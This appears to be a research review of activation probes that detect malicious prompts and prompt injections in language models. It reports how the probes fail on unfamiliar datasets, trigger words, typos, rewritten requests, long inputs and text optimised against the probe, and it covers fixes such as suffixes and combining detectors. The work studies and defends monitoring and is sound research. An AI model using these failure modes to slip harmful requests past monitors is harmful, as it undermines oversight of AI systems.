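The results vary widely around these averages, both between datasets and between models. On Llama, leaving a dataset out of training lowered the probe's accuracy on that dataset by 1 point in one case and 25 points in another. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a probe on another model will catch the same attack.

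Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising which dataset an input came from is often enough to get the label right. This is easy to do from Llama's activations, where a classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 89% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, detection got slightly worse overall. It rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that some directions carry information about both the dataset and harm. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, because deleting 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC.

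A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in topic, format and length as well as in the kind of attack. Leave-one-dataset-out results therefore measure how well a probe transfers in general, but not how much of a failure is due to unfamiliar inserted text.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Probes trained on narrower data do much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one harmless dataset and one malicious one, using the last token's final-layer activation. Accuracy was nearly always above 99% on new examples from the same two datasets. On two malicious datasets absent from training, AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B detected between 7.5% and 41.7% of the prompts. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B detected 1.2% of the AdvBench prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts.

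Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 16 other datasets and detected 91% of the examples in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. Variety in the training data is the most obvious reason for the improvement, though the set-ups also differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues tested what their classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A classifier for Llama that was 99.5% accurate on the original test recognised only 20.6% of these copies as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers respond to instruction patterns and trigger words rather than to harm.

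When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, far better than the probes did. This is the opposite of the UnifiedQA result, although Wang and colleagues don't report how the models judged the harmless copies, which were the hardest test for the probes. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold and no AUROC, so some of the near-zero scores may come from a poorly placed threshold.

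Nobody was trying to fool the probes in these experiments. A probe that responds to phrasing could even look robust in a jailbreak test, because an inserted prefix or suffix does not change the phrasing of the request.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Probes transfer better when their task is to detect the inserted text itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model reads on a user's behalf. They recorded the last token's activation after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had also read the document. The probe uses the difference:

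$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task}).$$

The subtraction removes much of what the user's task contributes. Abdelnabi and colleagues then trained logistic regression to separate clean documents from ones with an injected instruction. They trained on harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested on ones that included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. At the best layer tested, AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters.

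The probe responds to more than the presence of a question in a document. In one test on Phi-3 3.8B, the clean documents contained the same questions as the injected documents, but written as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering..."). AUROC was 0.997 at layer 23 but only 0.577 at layer 7.

Fomin objects that this test holds out types of attack but not datasets. That's partly fair, since many of the test documents come from the same question-answering collection as the training documents. Others, though, come from a collection that training didn't use. On a private, more varied set of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, other languages and subtler injections, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar data brought it back to 0.989, so the information was still linearly readable and the original probe had missed some of it.

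Probes for hidden instructions may transfer well because all such instructions tell the model to do something in text that should only contain information. Detecting these instructions is a different task from determining whether a statement is true or a request is harmful despite inserted text. A second detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues trained on the same activations gave similar readings whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so a positive result doesn't mean that the attack worked.

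### Ordinary typos

Haller and colleagues found that typos, though not hostile, harm truth probes even when the training data contains them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how typos affect probes that detect malicious inputs and were trained on clean prompts. They measured how much an edit changes the direction of the activation at the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B.

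| Edit | Tokens before the probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° |
| Question mark becomes full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark becomes slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| *An unrelated prompt, for comparison* | – | 34.6° |

A typo rotates the activation at the misspelt token by 43 to 56 degrees, but less than 15% of that effect remains ten tokens later. A probe on the last token is therefore most vulnerable to typos at the end of a message.

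For the detection test, David and colleagues made up to five small edits to each prompt, 3.3 on average. The possible edits were two neighbouring-key typos, a misplaced capital, a changed question mark and an added or missing full stop. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the share of attacks detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Detection at 1% false alarms is more sensitive than AUROC because it depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Most malicious prompts kept almost the same score, but 5% dropped by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

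Resetting the threshold doesn't repair this loss, because the 85.4% was already measured with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms at 1% on the misspelt prompts. A shift common to all scores therefore can't be the cause. Training on prompts with random typos raised detection to 93.8%. David and colleagues give detection rates for individual edits only for this retrained probe. These rates range from 93.8% when a final full stop becomes a slash to 98.0% when a question mark becomes a full stop.

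A better fix was to add a fixed, neutral suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, then train and read the probe at the end of the suffix. Detection was then 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelt ones. The suffix puts the probe far enough from the typos that most of their effect has faded. The system discards the suffix before the model answers, so the reply doesn't change.

Reading many tokens also helps against a few typos near the end, but it helps less when typos are spread throughout the text. With a typo in every second word, probes that weight tokens by attention or take the highest-scoring ones lost about 4 points of detection, while a small neural network whose outputs are averaged over all tokens lost 17.

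### Scores that drift between datasets

All the detection rates above come from random splits. David and colleagues also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 29 datasets, where a fixed threshold often failed badly. The linear probe flagged 99.6% of the harmless conversations in one tool-use dataset as malicious, compared with 0.5% of the harmless instructions in another.

Scores can drift in scale in this way even if each probe still ranks examples well within each dataset. Suppose a malicious prompt scores 0.9 and a harmless one 0.8 in one dataset, while in another they score 0.3 and 0.2. AUROC is 1 within each dataset but 0.75 when the scores are pooled, because the malicious prompt at 0.3 ranks below the harmless one at 0.8. On the seven datasets that contained both labels, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 when computed separately for each dataset and was 0.796 when pooled, so drift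 between datasets explains little of its poor result. Drift explains more for the neural-network probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.747.

Choosing a new threshold for each dataset brings the false-alarm rate back to 1% but doesn't make the linear probe good at detecting attacks. At those thresholds, its detection rate on clean prompts averaged only 38.9% and ranged from 0.5% to 93.5% across datasets.

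The neutral suffix raised this average to 47.2%. But typos lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it, so the suffix no longer protected the probe from typos. Detection on misspelt prompts was still better with the suffix, at about 43% compared with 35%. The suffix's near-complete repair therefore holds only for the kinds of data the probe had trained on.

### A suffix the defender adds

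A suffix with a more useful instruction might help more than a neutral one. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared several such suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and held out one dataset at a time. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no suffix.

| What the suffix does | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
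|---|---|---|---|
| States an unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Asks the model to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Asks it to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Asks it to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The last suffix helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for "A" or "B" worked about as well, even though the labels meant nothing. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more for ranking than the classes it names. But at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, naming the real classes raised detection on Llama by 20 points, while the meaningless labels lowered it by 8.

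David and Fomin also looked at how a suffix changes the activations. For each source of malicious prompts, they computed the difference-in-means direction between those prompts and harmless ones. On Gemma, the directions from different sources were nearly at right angles without a suffix, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding a classification suffix raised the average to 0.90, so the directions nearly lined up. They then built a direction from all the sources but one and tested it on the missing source. AUROC rose from 0.74 without the suffix to about 0.93 with it.

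This is the most direct evidence that the same kind of harm can have different directions in different datasets, and that added text can align them. But the alignment explains only part of the suffix's benefit. Every suffix on Gemma, even the unrelated fact, raised the transfer AUROC to about 0.93, so the alignment can't explain why some suffixes helped the trained probe more than others. The trained probe also averaged 0.917 without a suffix, so logistic regression had already found a direction that worked across most sources.

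The effect depends on how much room for improvement a model's probe has. Without a suffix, the transfer AUROC was already 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen, and it barely changed when David and Fomin added one. Across models and datasets, the trained probe's AUROC rose less where it started higher, with a correlation of −0.78. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a score of 0.98 can't rise by much. Llama doesn't fit this explanation very well, because its trained probe gained the most even though its directions already transferred well.

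David, Fomin and LeVi all work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and *When Benchmarks Lie* also comes from Zenity. The three papers share datasets and methods, so they don't confirm each other independently. They do report many results that wouldn't help sell a probe, including the weak detection rates on unfamiliar data. The suffix tests cover only single-turn, chat-style prompts, so they don't show whether the gains extend to the long tool transcripts that agents produce.

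### Probes in production

AI companies now use probes to monitor their own models, and their tests come closer to isolating the effect of inserted text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several kinds of input absent from training. One test applied existing jailbreaks to the same requests used in the short-prompt test, so the two results can be compared directly.

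The table shows the share of attacks that each of three detectors missed. The simplest is a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. The selected probe is non-linear and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. The third detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the input.

| Attacks | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
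| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Same requests with existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests inside very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The selected probe missed only 2.4% of requests with existing jailbreaks but 42.5% of the rewritten ones, which shows that robustness to one kind of text doesn't predict robustness to another. It missed fewer requests with jailbreak text than without it, so it may have been detecting the jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues didn't include harmless requests with the same jailbreak text, which would have tested this.

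The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, in an input of 900,000 tokens where every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless input, so the probe can miss the request even if the request's activations haven't changed.

Kramár and colleagues also tested linear probes that were trained in the same way but scored each input by the highest value of a running average. The share of attacks missed fell from 99.1% to 1.7% on long inputs and from 70.5% to 3.0% on existing jailbreaks, so a linear probe can find these attacks if the scoring doesn't dilute them. But false alarms also rose, from 0.5% to 13.6% on long harmless inputs and from 8% to 75% on harmless conversations about security.

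Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar advantage for combining detectors. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations came close to separately trained classifiers in resisting jailbreaks. The probe's errors on jailbreak attempts were also less correlated with the classifiers' errors than the classifiers' errors were with each other. A text that gets past one type of detector is therefore less likely to get past the other.

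### Text optimised against the probe

A probe that withstands text aimed only at the model's behaviour may still fail on text optimised against the probe itself, which is a harder test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can't show whether a probe would pass this harder test, as Fomin acknowledges, because the held-out prompts are fixed before anyone trains the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite researchers who argue that such a reduction may be impossible.
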